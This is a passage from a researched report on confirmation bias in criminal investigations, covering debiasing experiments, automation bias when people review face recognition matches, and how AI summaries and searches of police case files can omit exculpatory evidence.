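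A likely reason is that people can list two other suspects without looking again at the first, but have to go back to the evidence against him to say why he might be innocent. O'Brien also found that the bias grew worse when participants expected to have to persuade someone else of their theory, as police must whenever they apply for a warrant. Her participants were students, though, doing a paper exercise without the pressure of a real murder inquiry.

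*Have you considered the opposite?* (Fahsing, Rachlew and May, 2023) tested a similar prompt on 100 sworn police officers. One group was told to consider the opposite of their theory, while a control group received no extra instruction. The paper measured which alternative hypotheses the officers wrote down and called the effect promising. The experiment shows that a prompt can get officers to list more of the useful alternatives, but not that they then judge evidence better. O'Brien's results suggest that listing alternatives does not by itself make people treat the first suspect more fairly.

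Other experiments have also changed people's reasoning without changing their conclusions. Maegherman and colleagues asked 173 people to decide a murder case. Some had to justify their verdict, some had to describe how they reached it, some had to try to falsify it, and a control group did none of these. Those who described their reasoning or tried to falsify their verdict used more of the exonerating evidence, while those who only justified it did not. But the groups did not differ significantly in how guilty they thought the defendant was. People who used more exonerating evidence were more likely to acquit, but that may be because people already inclined to acquit mention such evidence more.

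Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, had 306 mock jurors rate pieces of evidence repeatedly as they read a case. Their ratings drifted toward their early leaning without their noticing. Asking jurors to play devil's advocate on each piece of evidence did not reduce the drift, which seems to conflict with O'Brien's result. Perhaps arguing against a whole theory works better than arguing against one item at a time, but no experiment has compared the two directly. Carbone found no such drift among public defenders.

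### The German police experiment

Lenz and colleagues ran the closest test of these ideas on police. They gave 293 current and future German officers a version of the Schiedam case, with Kees B. renamed so that nobody would recognise him. The file mentioned his earlier advances and his confession, and the surviving boy was also under suspicion. Half the officers had to name the likely culprit and list the evidence against that person. The other half had to reconstruct two possible scenarios.

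The officers then received new evidence that the attack had happened between 17:15 and 17:34, and that B. could not have reached the park before 17:27. He would have had at most seven minutes to find the children, lead them into the bushes, attack them and flee. Within each half, some officers had to list how this evidence supported their first answer, and others how it contradicted it. Each officer then proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated B.'s guilt from 0 to 100.

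| First task | Then looked for support | Then looked for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest suspect | 41.98 | 43.97 |
| Reconstruct two scenarios | 44.32 | 44.70 |

The table shows the average guilt ratings. B. was innocent, so lower ratings are more accurate. Neither instruction helped. The researchers compared five statistical models, giving each an initial probability of 20%. After the results, the model with no effects had a probability of 75%.

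The proposed next steps did improve. Officers who reconstructed scenarios suggested more steps aimed at the evidence instead of at one person, and officers who looked for contradictions suggested more steps that could prove an assumption wrong. For example, an officer might propose asking B.'s colleagues whether he left straight after clocking out. Better next steps could matter more than better ratings, because what officers investigate determines what evidence others can judge.

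But the effect is fragile. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the 237 officers who had followed both instructions. If the instructions worked by changing how people reason, the effect should have been stronger in this group, but it mostly vanished. Looking for contradictions still led to more steps aimed at the evidence, but no other effect clearly survived. The steps were also hard to judge, and two people coding the same answers agreed on only 51% to 56% of them.

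There may have been little bias to correct. Of the 159 officers whose first answers clearly pointed to one suspect, more chose the surviving boy than B. An instruction to doubt the case against B. can have little effect on someone who doesn't suspect him. The participants were also young, averaging 25 years old, and most were still in training.

Experience did not clearly protect against bias. Officers who had worked in criminal investigation rated B.'s guilt about nine points higher than the others did. By contrast, a German study of legal professionals that Maegherman describes found less bias among specialists judging cases in their own field.

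### Comparing hypotheses on paper

Intelligence agencies have tried to reduce confirmation bias with the analysis of competing hypotheses, a written method developed by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. A receipt that fits both Tagg's guilt and his innocence would get the same mark in both columns, showing that it doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

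In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use the method, after half a day's training, or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was a tribe with a probability of 46%.

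| What the analysts did | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts overlooked fewer facts but were no more accurate overall. They also skipped steps and applied their scoring inconsistently. The method gives no guidance on starting odds, which may be why so few of them used the population shares. In a police case, the equivalent would be filling in a careful table about Tagg while ignoring the chance that the burglar was never in the database.

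Other results are also mixed. The method reduced bias in the USS Iowa experiment, but only for participants without professional analysis experience. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students either an explanation of the method or general information about biases. The students could ask six questions about a suspect from a list of 24, half about incriminating information and half about exonerating information. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no bias for the method to reduce, and the students did not apply the method properly.

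A simpler tool, a form asking how well each piece of evidence fits an alternative scenario, did better at first. In experiments by the Dutch psychologist Eric Rassin, people who filled in the form rated the suspect's guilt lower than people who only read about the scenario. But according to Lenz and colleagues, a later study of police officers in a case with a confession did not reproduce the benefit.

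### The Dutch reforms

After B.'s exoneration, the Dutch Public Prosecution Service commissioned a report, published in 2005, that found extensive failings by investigators and prosecutors. One reform was *Tegenspraak* (roughly "contradiction"), in which an investigator from outside the team reviews a major case and asks whether the evidence supports the team's theory, whether the team has pursued other lines of inquiry, and whether it had good reasons for rejecting other theories.

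Researchers have studied these reviewers through case files and interviews. Salet and Terpstra found that the reviewers had a subtle influence, but saw no evidence that they radically changed the course of investigations. Some reviewers hoped to become detectives themselves or wanted to stay on good terms with colleagues, which made them less willing to object. Lenz and colleagues add that a reviewer's effectiveness depends heavily on how open the team's leader is to criticism. Reviewers may well have the least effect on the leaders whose theories most need challenging.

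Investigators interviewed by Groenendaal and Helsloot said the reviewers gave sound advice and made people more aware of tunnel vision. They could not say whether the reforms had prevented any wrongful convictions. Prevented convictions are hard to count, and a reviewer who stops a bad theory early leaves little trace in the file.

What the reviewer sees first may also matter. Kerstholt and Eikelboom asked independent crime analysts to assess a realistic case, and found that knowing the team's working theory influenced the analysts' conclusions. A reviewer could read the evidence and write down his own account of the crime before learning whom the team suspects. He would still depend on the team for the file, so he could not weigh a recording that nobody had collected.

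The Dutch police also developed the Scenario Reconstruction Method, from which Lenz and colleagues took their two instructions. Investigators begin with what happened instead of who did it. They treat individuals as persons of interest until the reconstruction is done, write several scenarios, and look for evidence that would rule each one out. It is harder to start from the event when a tool such as face recognition has supplied a name on the first day.

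### From prompts to procedure

Because lighter remedies have failed, many researchers conclude that investigators need help built into their work at every stage of a case. A review cited by Lenz and colleagues found that warnings about bias are not enough, and Maegherman reports that training has limited effects that fade over time. In the German experiment, single instructions did not change how strongly officers believed the suspect was guilty. People also tend to see bias in others but not in themselves. In a survey of forensic examiners, most agreed that bias was a problem in forensic science generally, but only a small minority thought it might affect their own judgement.

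It is a weak assumption that a longer procedure will succeed where a short instruction failed. The paper on the German experiment calls for randomised trials of the full Scenario Reconstruction Method and says that little is known about its effectiveness. The evidence on Dutch reviewers comes from interviews and files, without a comparison group. The trained intelligence analysts skipped steps even when they had a written procedure in front of them.

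The evidence that short prompts fail is also weaker than it looks, because O'Brien's prompt worked and two of the studies that found no benefit may have had no bias to remove. Her result supports asking detectives to write down why their suspect might be innocent, preferably with a check that could confirm those reasons. There is less evidence for asking only for a list of other suspects.

In a 2018 study by Lidén and colleagues, described by Maegherman, prosecutors tended to favour guilt after they had decided to press charges but not before. This is a reason to put the question to detectives before they apply for a warrant, when they can still drop the theory without admitting a mistake to a judge.

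A procedure can also require actions that don't depend on the detective's state of mind. A form that tells him to keep an open mind is easy to fill in without doing so. If he has to ask Tagg's sister for her router log before he can apply for a warrant, he'll obtain the log even if he is certain that Tagg is guilty. He may then discount it, as he did the restaurant receipt, but it will be in the file for a supervisor or prosecutor to weigh. Software could run some of these checks automatically. None of the experiments described here tested a compulsory alibi check, so nobody yet knows how many wrongful arrests it would prevent.

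## How a tool's output sways the person checking it

Police who use face recognition often say that a human reviews every match to catch the software's mistakes. But reviewers usually see the software's answer, and often a score and the candidate's criminal record, before forming their own view of the faces. This exposes them to two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Contextual bias occurs when irrelevant information affects a judgement, as when knowing that a suspect has confessed affects a fingerprint examiner's conclusion. Either bias can lead a reviewer to a theory, and confirmation bias can then lead them to favour evidence that supports it.

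What witnesses are told can also weaken exculpatory evidence. According to *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence*, witnesses who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi withdrew their support when they learned that he had confessed. Owen Tagg's sister might waver too if a detective told her that software had matched her brother to the burglar, though the research concerned confessions rather than software matches.

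### Random scores and random histories

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 American adults to act as face examiners in two searches. In each search, the volunteers saw a suspect's face from real surveillance footage and three photographs that face recognition software had supposedly returned. The researchers had actually found the photographs online by looking for similar faces, so all three men were presumably innocent. Volunteers rated each man's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

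In one search, all the faces were of white men, and the researchers gave the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 at random. Faces given a 98 got an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for a 90 and 3.20 for an 84. The scores changed how alike the faces seemed, but not whom people picked. Of the 110 volunteers who picked somebody, 38 chose the man with the 98, 35 the 90 and 37 the 84.

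In the other search, all the faces were of Black men, and the random information was biographical. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 volunteers who picked somebody, 43 chose the man with the convictions, 22 chose the man who had been in prison at the time, and 19 chose the Coast Guard veteran.

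The 22 picks are troubling because the man's perfect alibi was on the screen beside his face. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some volunteers noticed that he had been in prison but not when. The volunteers paid poor attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes in a six-question check on what they had seen. A police reviewer working through a long candidate list could make the same mistake.

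In the search with scores, 74% of volunteers picked an innocent man, and 57% did so in the search with biographies. These figures show that many people will pick somebody from a list that does not contain the offender, even when they can answer "none of them". They do not measure how many errors the added information caused, because no group saw the faces without it. All three scores were high, which may have encouraged volunteers to pick somebody. Because the race of the faces differed between the two searches, the experiment cannot establish whether a criminal record sways people more than a score does.

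### How a label changes the judgement

An earlier experiment did include people who saw no added information. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs. The rest judged whether each of 12 pairs of faces showed one person or two. For some volunteers, each pair carried a label reading "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from either a computer or another person. Half of these volunteers saw one label on a given pair and the other half saw the opposite label, so the labels gave no information.

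Volunteers comparing faces wrongly judged two different people to be the same person 19% of the time without labels, 25% of the time after a "same person" label, and 17% of the time after a "different people" label. The effect was nearly identical whether the label came from a computer or a person, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's answer can therefore be swayed in the same way as someone checking the software, which weakens rules that require two sign-offs.

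Howard and colleagues also analysed the judgements using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can tell true pairs from false ones and how much resemblance they require before they say "same". The labels had no clear effect on how well reviewers told the pairs apart, but they shifted the amount of resemblance required, and reviewers who read "same person" required less.

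Seeing a "same person" label first makes a reviewer's agreement weaker evidence. Without labels, volunteers said "same" for 70% of pairs that showed the same person and 19% of pairs that showed different people, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. After a "same person" label, the figures were 72% and 25%, and the ratio was 2.9. In a police search the ratio is probably lower, as it is for lineup picks.

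The effect grows when the face is harder to see, as it was in the image of a masked man that led police to Christopher Gatlin. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test with 150 people, some of whom saw pairs in which one photograph had a digitally added face mask. The masks more than doubled the labels' effect on how much resemblance people required to call two faces a match. People who saw the masks were less accurate but just as confident.

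Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested memory instead of side-by-side comparison. They showed 195 people short clips of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph. Before most of the photographs, they told them that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had said the photograph did or did not match.

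The table shows how often volunteers accepted a false match in the three experiments.

| Experiment | Told "same" | Told "different" | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | 25% | 17% | 19% |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 21% | 16% | 14% |
| Barragan and colleagues, masks | 33% | 13% | – |
| Curley and colleagues | 24% | 17% | 21% |

Without masks, the difference that Barragan and colleagues found was small enough to be chance.

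Curley and colleagues also gave their 195 volunteers a standard test of face recognition ability, and those who scored higher were no less swayed. This suggests that ordinary differences in skill offer little protection, although the test did not predict how accurate volunteers were in the experiment. Only one volunteer scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the result is almost no evidence about the super-recognisers whom some police forces use to identify faces.

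### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

A human check is useful only if the person can tell when the software is wrong. In three experiments reported in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues gave people real answers from a face-matching system that was right about 93% of the time. Participants' accuracy dropped steeply when the system was wrong, and on average people using the system did no better than the system alone. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock attribute a similar result in their earlier work to people overruling correct answers and failing to correct wrong ones.

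Better facial recognition software may not make the reviewer's job easier. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2026) cites recent work suggesting that newer algorithms return incorrect matches that look more convincing.

Telling reviewers how often the software is wrong is a simple remedy, but in two studies it did not clearly improve their performance. Barragan and colleagues told 334 people that the system was right either 65% or 95% of the time. Labels on masked faces then swayed them less than in the earlier test, especially those who had heard 65%, but they were no better at matching faces. Kokje and colleagues found that performance did not differ significantly whether the stated accuracy was 95%, 70% or "unknown". A police force would probably also quote the vendor's figure, which is likely to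 be high.

### Judging the face before seeing the answer

Forensic scientists have developed a stronger remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and records its features before seeing the suspect's material. The examiner can revise this first analysis later but must document any change. This guards against circular reasoning, in which an examiner looks at a suspect's fingerprint and then "finds" its features in a smudged print from the scene. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved towards this order partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning in the Brandon Mayfield case.

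An expanded version of the method also covers other information about the case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only what is relevant to their task, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

A face search for the burglar in Tagg's case could work like this:

1. An examiner who knows nothing about the case sees only the frame from the camera opposite the chemist's. She records whether it is clear enough to compare, which features she can see and which are hidden.
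2. The software shows her the candidates in random order, without names, scores or criminal records. The screen reminds her that the burglar may not be in the database and offers "none of these" as a normal answer.
3. She records a judgement on each face, including any differences from the burglar.
4. The software then reveals the scores and the original ranking. She can change her answer, but the log keeps both versions and her reasons.
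5. A second examiner repeats the process without knowing the first one's answer.
6. The detective receives both logs and checks the facts about any remaining candidate, including where he was that night.

When an examiner picks someone from an ordinary candidate list, nobody can tell at the time whether the pick is wrong. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it, so that choosing one of them is an obvious error.

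The last step in the list matters because hiding case facts from the examiner could also hide exculpatory evidence. A candidate's prison record has no bearing on whether two faces match, but it can prove that he was somewhere else at the time of the crime, so somebody must look at it after the face judgement. Many of Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers apparently misread a line of text beside a photograph. Asking the detective directly whether the candidate could have been at the scene might work better, but Stewart and Kukucka did not test that.

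The logs can themselves be exculpatory. If an examiner first rejected Tagg because his ears were the wrong shape and accepted him only after seeing his score, the defence could use her initial rejection.

### What researchers have tested

An experiment on working fingerprint examiners, described by Stewart and Kukucka, supports shuffling a tool's list of candidates. Researchers searched a fingerprint database and randomised the order of the results. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was.

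The evidence for hiding scores is weaker. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026), Naser, Tessitore and colleagues copied the search screen used by Italian police, whose system always returns 50 candidates. They asked 180 untrained people to look for a face they had just studied. One group saw similarity percentages, one saw none, and one saw them but was told to ignore them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

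The same experiment casts doubt on a common recommendation to show candidates one at a time. When the right person was missing from the list, volunteers wrongly picked somebody 28% of the time when shown a grid of faces, 40% when shown one face at a time and 41% when shown four at a time. The difference between the grid and single faces was not quite statistically significant. Research on eyewitness lineups has generally favoured single faces, but a witness relies on memory, while a reviewer can look back at the original image.

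Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, came closest to testing whether people should make their own judgment before seeing a tool's answer. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two to ten seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer from a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% on the first answer to 78.9% on the final one, still well below the system's.

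When the system was wrong, volunteers often gave up a correct first answer. Those who had said they were guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had said "definitely". Across all the pairs, volunteers switched to the system's answer in 16% of cases when it was right and 18% when it was wrong, so they had little idea when to trust it. Following the system still helped because it was nearly always right, but the top candidate in a police search may be wrong far more often.

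Hua and colleagues had no group that saw the system's answer first, so their experiment does not show whether judging first is better. Their volunteers also could not look at the faces again before deciding. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that judging first makes people less likely to accept wrong AI advice. They also describe emerging face-matching research in which judging first changed how people relied on the AI but not their overall accuracy. None of the face experiments described here tested the full procedure on police reviewers. For now, the procedure's surest benefit is that it records what the examiner thought before the software's answer could influence her.

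### Two objections

These volunteers were not trained examiners, which limits the evidence, and there are signs that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match. But many people who review police searches have no such training. Stewart and Kukucka cite U.S. Government Accountability Office figures that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users in seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

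Expertise does not reliably prevent bias. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. In another, irrelevant information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as it swayed students. Stewart and Kukucka call for research on whether training and experience reduce bias in face searches. The size of the effect on trained face examiners is still unknown.

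The other objection is that hiding a score wastes evidence, since a higher score from the same software generally does make a match more likely. Scores may also do less harm than bare verdicts. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people were equally accurate with either, but those who saw only the verdict leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

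However, people do not use the information in scores well. When Kokje and colleagues added scores to the system's verdicts, overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point and people became more certain, but they were no better at catching the system's errors. Those errors tended to have scores near the cut-off between "match" and "mismatch", which could have warned people. Software could flag such borderline scores automatically.

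Sequential unmasking delays the software's score until the person has made their own judgement. This makes the score more useful, because combining the two works best when the person judged independently. Barragan and colleagues cite earlier research in which averaging a human judgement with a software score improved accuracy.

Some forensic scientists similarly argue that examiners who know more about a case reach more accurate conclusions. But *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it lowers the standard an examiner applies.

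Investigators can end up counting the same fact twice. Suppose an examiner is undecided about Tagg's face but calls it a match because he has an old theft conviction, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The detective treats her opinion as separate evidence and then also counts the conviction himself. Counting the conviction once raises the 45% chance that the top candidate is the burglar to 55%, and counting it twice raises it to 65%.

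## What AI searches and summaries of case files leave out

A person checking a face match can see both photographs, but a detective who asks software about a 900-page file sees only the passages it returns or its summary of them. If a page outside those passages points to somebody else, nothing on the screen shows it.

### The platforms

Several companies now sell broadly similar case-file platforms to police and prosecutors. The products transcribe recordings and answer questions about the file, and they typically also translate foreign languages and label images.

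One of the most widely reported tools is Longeye, from a San Francisco company of the same name. Its founder, Guillaume Delépine, told Government Technology, in *Can a New AI-Powered Platform Help Police Close Cases?*, that the software analysed 537 jail calls in an open homicide case and flagged a few seconds in which a speaker seemed to admit a shooting. In Oklahoma City, Detective Lauren Cunningham used to spend about 20 hours a week monitoring murder suspects' jail calls and now spends less than five, according to *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* in The Indiana Lawyer. Longeye has also announced a feature that drafts warrants and affidavits from case evidence.

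The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* describes competing products from Tranquility AI, Truleo and Allometric. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* covers another, Closure. Avon and Somerset Police in England use Söze, which an Australian company developed.

| Platform | What goes in | What comes out | Users and price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
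| Longeye | Phone data, jail calls, emails, handwritten notes, images, spreadsheets, location data | Search results, timelines, maps, summaries, draft warrants | 35 agencies; $5,000 a year for a force of 20 officers | Government Technology; The Indiana Lawyer; Longeye |
| TimePilot (Tranquility AI) | Camera footage, phone downloads, social media, payment records, prison calls | Summaries, answers, suggested investigative steps | At least 12 agencies, some using it free under grants | The Record |
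| Truleo | Whatever evidence the investigator provides | Summaries, automated reports, answers about the case | Hundreds of departments, by the company's count; $200 a month per user | The Record |
| Closure | Jail calls, interviews, photographs, old case files | Transcripts, translations, alternative theories and suspects | Anchorage police; $375,000 over five years | Axios |
| Söze | Photographs, video, audio, text | Search results, links and patterns in the evidence | Avon and Somerset Police; £448,500 for a trial year | Avon and Somerset PCC; Avon and Somerset Police |

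The largest TimePilot customer named on the company's website is the district attorney's office in New Orleans, which prosecuted Curtis Kyles.

Vendors mostly publish figures on speed, which don't measure whether a program finds alibis or other exculpatory evidence. Tranquility advertises that TimePilot does the work of ten investigators and cuts plea negotiations from 30 days to three. Delépine says Longeye processed 25 million files in the first months of 2026, which he equates to about 34 years of detective work. In Söze's first trial, according to The Independent, the software went through the evidence in 27 complex cases in 30 hours, compared with an estimated 81 years for a person.

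There is little independent evaluation of these tools. According to the College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026), most of the British forces' own evaluations suggest productivity gains, but police need more robust evidence of the tools' effects. In *SOZE* (2026), the notice approving a three-year contract, Avon and Somerset's elected police and crime commissioner credited an 18-month trial with "improved evidence discovery". Yet in *Use of AI Technologies*, a reply to a freedom of information request from September 2025, Avon and Somerset Police said it held no evaluations, audits or performance reviews of its AI systems. The commissioner may have relied on figures that the force does not regard as an evaluation, but the public cannot check them.

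In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government announced in June 2026 that up to ten forces would pilot AI to triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence, before a roll-out to all forces in England and Wales in 2027. It promised independent tests for accuracy and bias. An accuracy test that checks only whether the statements in a summary are true could still miss exculpatory evidence that the summary leaves out.

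### Invention and omission

A language model can invent something that the file does not support, or omit something in the file that the reader needed.

Hertfordshire police tried a tool that turned recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse into written statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reported that the statements contained invented details and were harder to read than those written by officers. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, quote one example, in which the tool wrote that a woman was "of average height and brown hair" although nobody in the interview had described her. Anyone with the recording can catch this error by checking whether the witness said it.

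Longeye made a related mistake when it flagged a phone call as a confession. The suspect's priest had been reading him a Bible passage in Spanish about confessing sins. Detectives played the 15-second clip, recognised the passage and moved on. But if the suspect had told his mother in another call who really fired the gun, and the software had not flagged it, the detectives would have had no clip to check.

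Longeye attaches linked citations to its analyses so that officers can open the source. A careful reader can use the links to check every sentence in a summary, but not to find facts the summary omits. Finding those means going back to the rest of the file, which is the work the police bought the software to avoid. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who has evaluated Truleo, told The Record that the promised savings "never fully materialize" for this reason.

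Having a second AI model check a summary does not easily solve the problem of omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, either a removed fact (298 copies) or an added or altered one (202 copies). Across eight designs, the checkers scored the flawed copy below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed, where guessing would give 50%.

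Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. They got better results by having it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The better of their two methods still caught only 37% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones. Both methods failed when the note referred to the missing fact elsewhere. They could fail in the same way on a summary of a police file that left out a witness's description of the burglar but later referred to "the description".

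### How an exculpatory item disappears

Suppose police trace a laptop stolen from the flat above the chemist's to a man named Dale Pinner, and download the data from his phone. The phone holds 40,000 messages, including these four.

| | Sent | From and to | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.40 p.m. on the night of the burglary | An unsaved number, to Pinner | Got a laptop for you, £50 |
| B | 10.43 p.m. | The same number, to Pinner | I'll be slow, knee's bad again |
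| C | 9.15 the next morning | Pinner, to a friend | Think it was Owen who brought it but it was dark, could have been anyone |
| D | 11.30 the next morning | Pinner, to the same friend | Owen was round his sister's from ten, she just told me |

Message B fits the neighbour's account of a man with a bad limp leaving the yard, and Owen Tagg has no limp. The neighbour and the sender did not influence each other, so the two items are independent evidence that police have the wrong man. Software can lose evidence like this at any stage between the upload and the finished summary.

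**The item was never uploaded.** Longeye searches only what police upload, which keeps out unreliable material from the internet but also means it cannot find the bus recording that nobody requested, or the constable's note if it is still on paper. If a detective asks whether anything in the case supports Tagg's alibi, the software may correctly report that it found nothing in the upload, even though the missing recording or note could support it. Some material is uploaded but only partly used. Mustafa and Husain (2026) note in *From Weapons to Events* that the AI tools studied so far in police work on body-camera footage use only the audio. If a witness silently points at the house the burglar ran to, a tool that reads the transcript will miss the gesture.

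**Transcription or translation fails.** Calder and colleagues warn that a model's safeguards may delete swear words, that a translation may soften a threat or an insult, and that tools may garble local dialect or misrepresent people with communication difficulties. Errors about who was speaking can be worse, because "I wasn't there" is a denial if a suspect says it, but if a witness says it, it means they didn't see what happened.

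Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on 27 publicly released recordings from British police cameras, totalling 118 minutes. The system that led on most measures attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. The footage did not support 13.6% of the events it reported. The recordings over-represent serious incidents and edited footage, so error rates in routine police work may differ. All the systems did worse on long recordings and noisy audio, which are both common in police work.

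**Detectives ask only about what they expect to find.** Jumana Musa, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, described to The Record an investigator who believes that a suspect committed a crime involving a gun, a red sweatshirt and a blue car. He asks the software to find those things, and it does, but the evidence he needs may be about something else.

The detective might search Pinner's messages for what connects Owen Tagg to the stolen laptop. A search by meaning would probably return A, C and D, which mention a laptop or Owen, but not B, which mentions neither. Software that also returned the messages sent just before and after each result would catch B, but not a remark made a week later about a limp.

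Investigators can also word a question in a way that assumes the answer. In a demonstration on Tranquility's website, a user asks TimePilot which leads about a Boston Marathon bombing suspect's travel to Russia need following up. The software lists steps that investigators should have taken and reasons to consider the travel "particularly significant". As The Record describes it, the answer includes no reasons to think the travel was unimportant. An AI agent that chooses its own searches may repeat this problem at every step.

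**Exculpatory passages can rank too low to be included.** Many tools answer a question by scoring every passage for relevance and giving the language model only the highest-ranked ones. If the limit is 20 passages, the 21st has no effect on the answer. The limit often stays the same for longer files, so the model receives a smaller share of them. It is unknown how often police software excludes exculpatory passages this way.

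Calder and colleagues discuss a video search for a "person on a bicycle" that misses some of the relevant frames. They point out that a manual search might take weeks, so finding some frames may be better than finding none. This is a fair reason to use the search for leads, but it does not justify a detective treating a blank result as a finding. If Tagg says he cycled past a certain camera at ten and the search finds no cyclist, how much that counts against him depends on the search's recall, as with the blank fingerprint search.

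**The summary hides a contradiction.** Suppose the software summarises the messages like this: "Pinner told a friend that Owen Tagg delivered the laptop. He also mentioned that Tagg had been at his sister's that night." Each sentence is based on a real message. But Pinner received the offer of the laptop at 10.40, so if Tagg was at his sister's from ten, he probably did not deliver it. The summary leaves out the time, and "also" makes evidence against the first sentence read like an extra detail.

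**Summaries can leave out a witness's doubt.** Pinner wrote that he thought it was Owen but that it "could have been anyone". In the summary, he simply identifies Owen. Suppose the hedged guess has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while a firm identification would have a ratio of 6. After the face search, the detective put the probability that it was Owen at 45%. Pinner's actual statement should raise that to 55%, but the summary would lead the detective to raise it to 83%.

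Links would help with the last two errors if the detective opened them. He would see Pinner's doubt in message C and the time in message D, but no link would take him to message B.

These losses add up when one tool's output goes into the next. If transcription, translation, search and summary each preserved 90% of the exculpatory items, and their errors were independent, only about 66% would survive all four. According to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*, a report led by Northumbria University warned that errors can compound in this way. Calder and colleagues point out that a mistake in a police case summary may reach the sentencing judge without a trial to expose it, because 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court in England and Wales end in guilty pleas.

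Software that drafts affidavits can carry an omission into the warrant application. A detective who never saw message B did not leave it out deliberately, so Tagg's lawyer would have to argue under *Franks* that the detective was reckless to swear to the draft without reading the messages it was based on.

### How much summaries omit

The measurements closest to police work come from civil lawsuits. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 language models summarise 100 American civil rights cases and compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. They told the models what was on the checklist and gave them the case documents directly, without a search step.

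The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries (its recall). Of the checklist information it did include, 66.6% matched theirs (its precision). Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points higher than their recall, so Dou and colleagues concluded that omission was the main failure. The models did well on simple items such as filing dates and badly on rarer ones such as settlements. Gemini's checklist score was about 10% lower on the longest cases (about 380,000 words) than on the shortest (very roughly 24,000 words).

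These models date from 2025 and newer ones are much stronger, so current tools probably have higher recall. An expert's summary is also just one judgement of what matters. The pattern is still worrying for police, because exculpatory items tend to resemble the rare entries on the checklist more than the filing dates. For example, a file may mention the suspect hundreds of times and a limp only once.

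The models could find more than their summaries contained. When Dou and colleagues had models extract checklist items from the documents piece by piece, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. Some of the omissions therefore come from asking for a short summary of a long record in one go.

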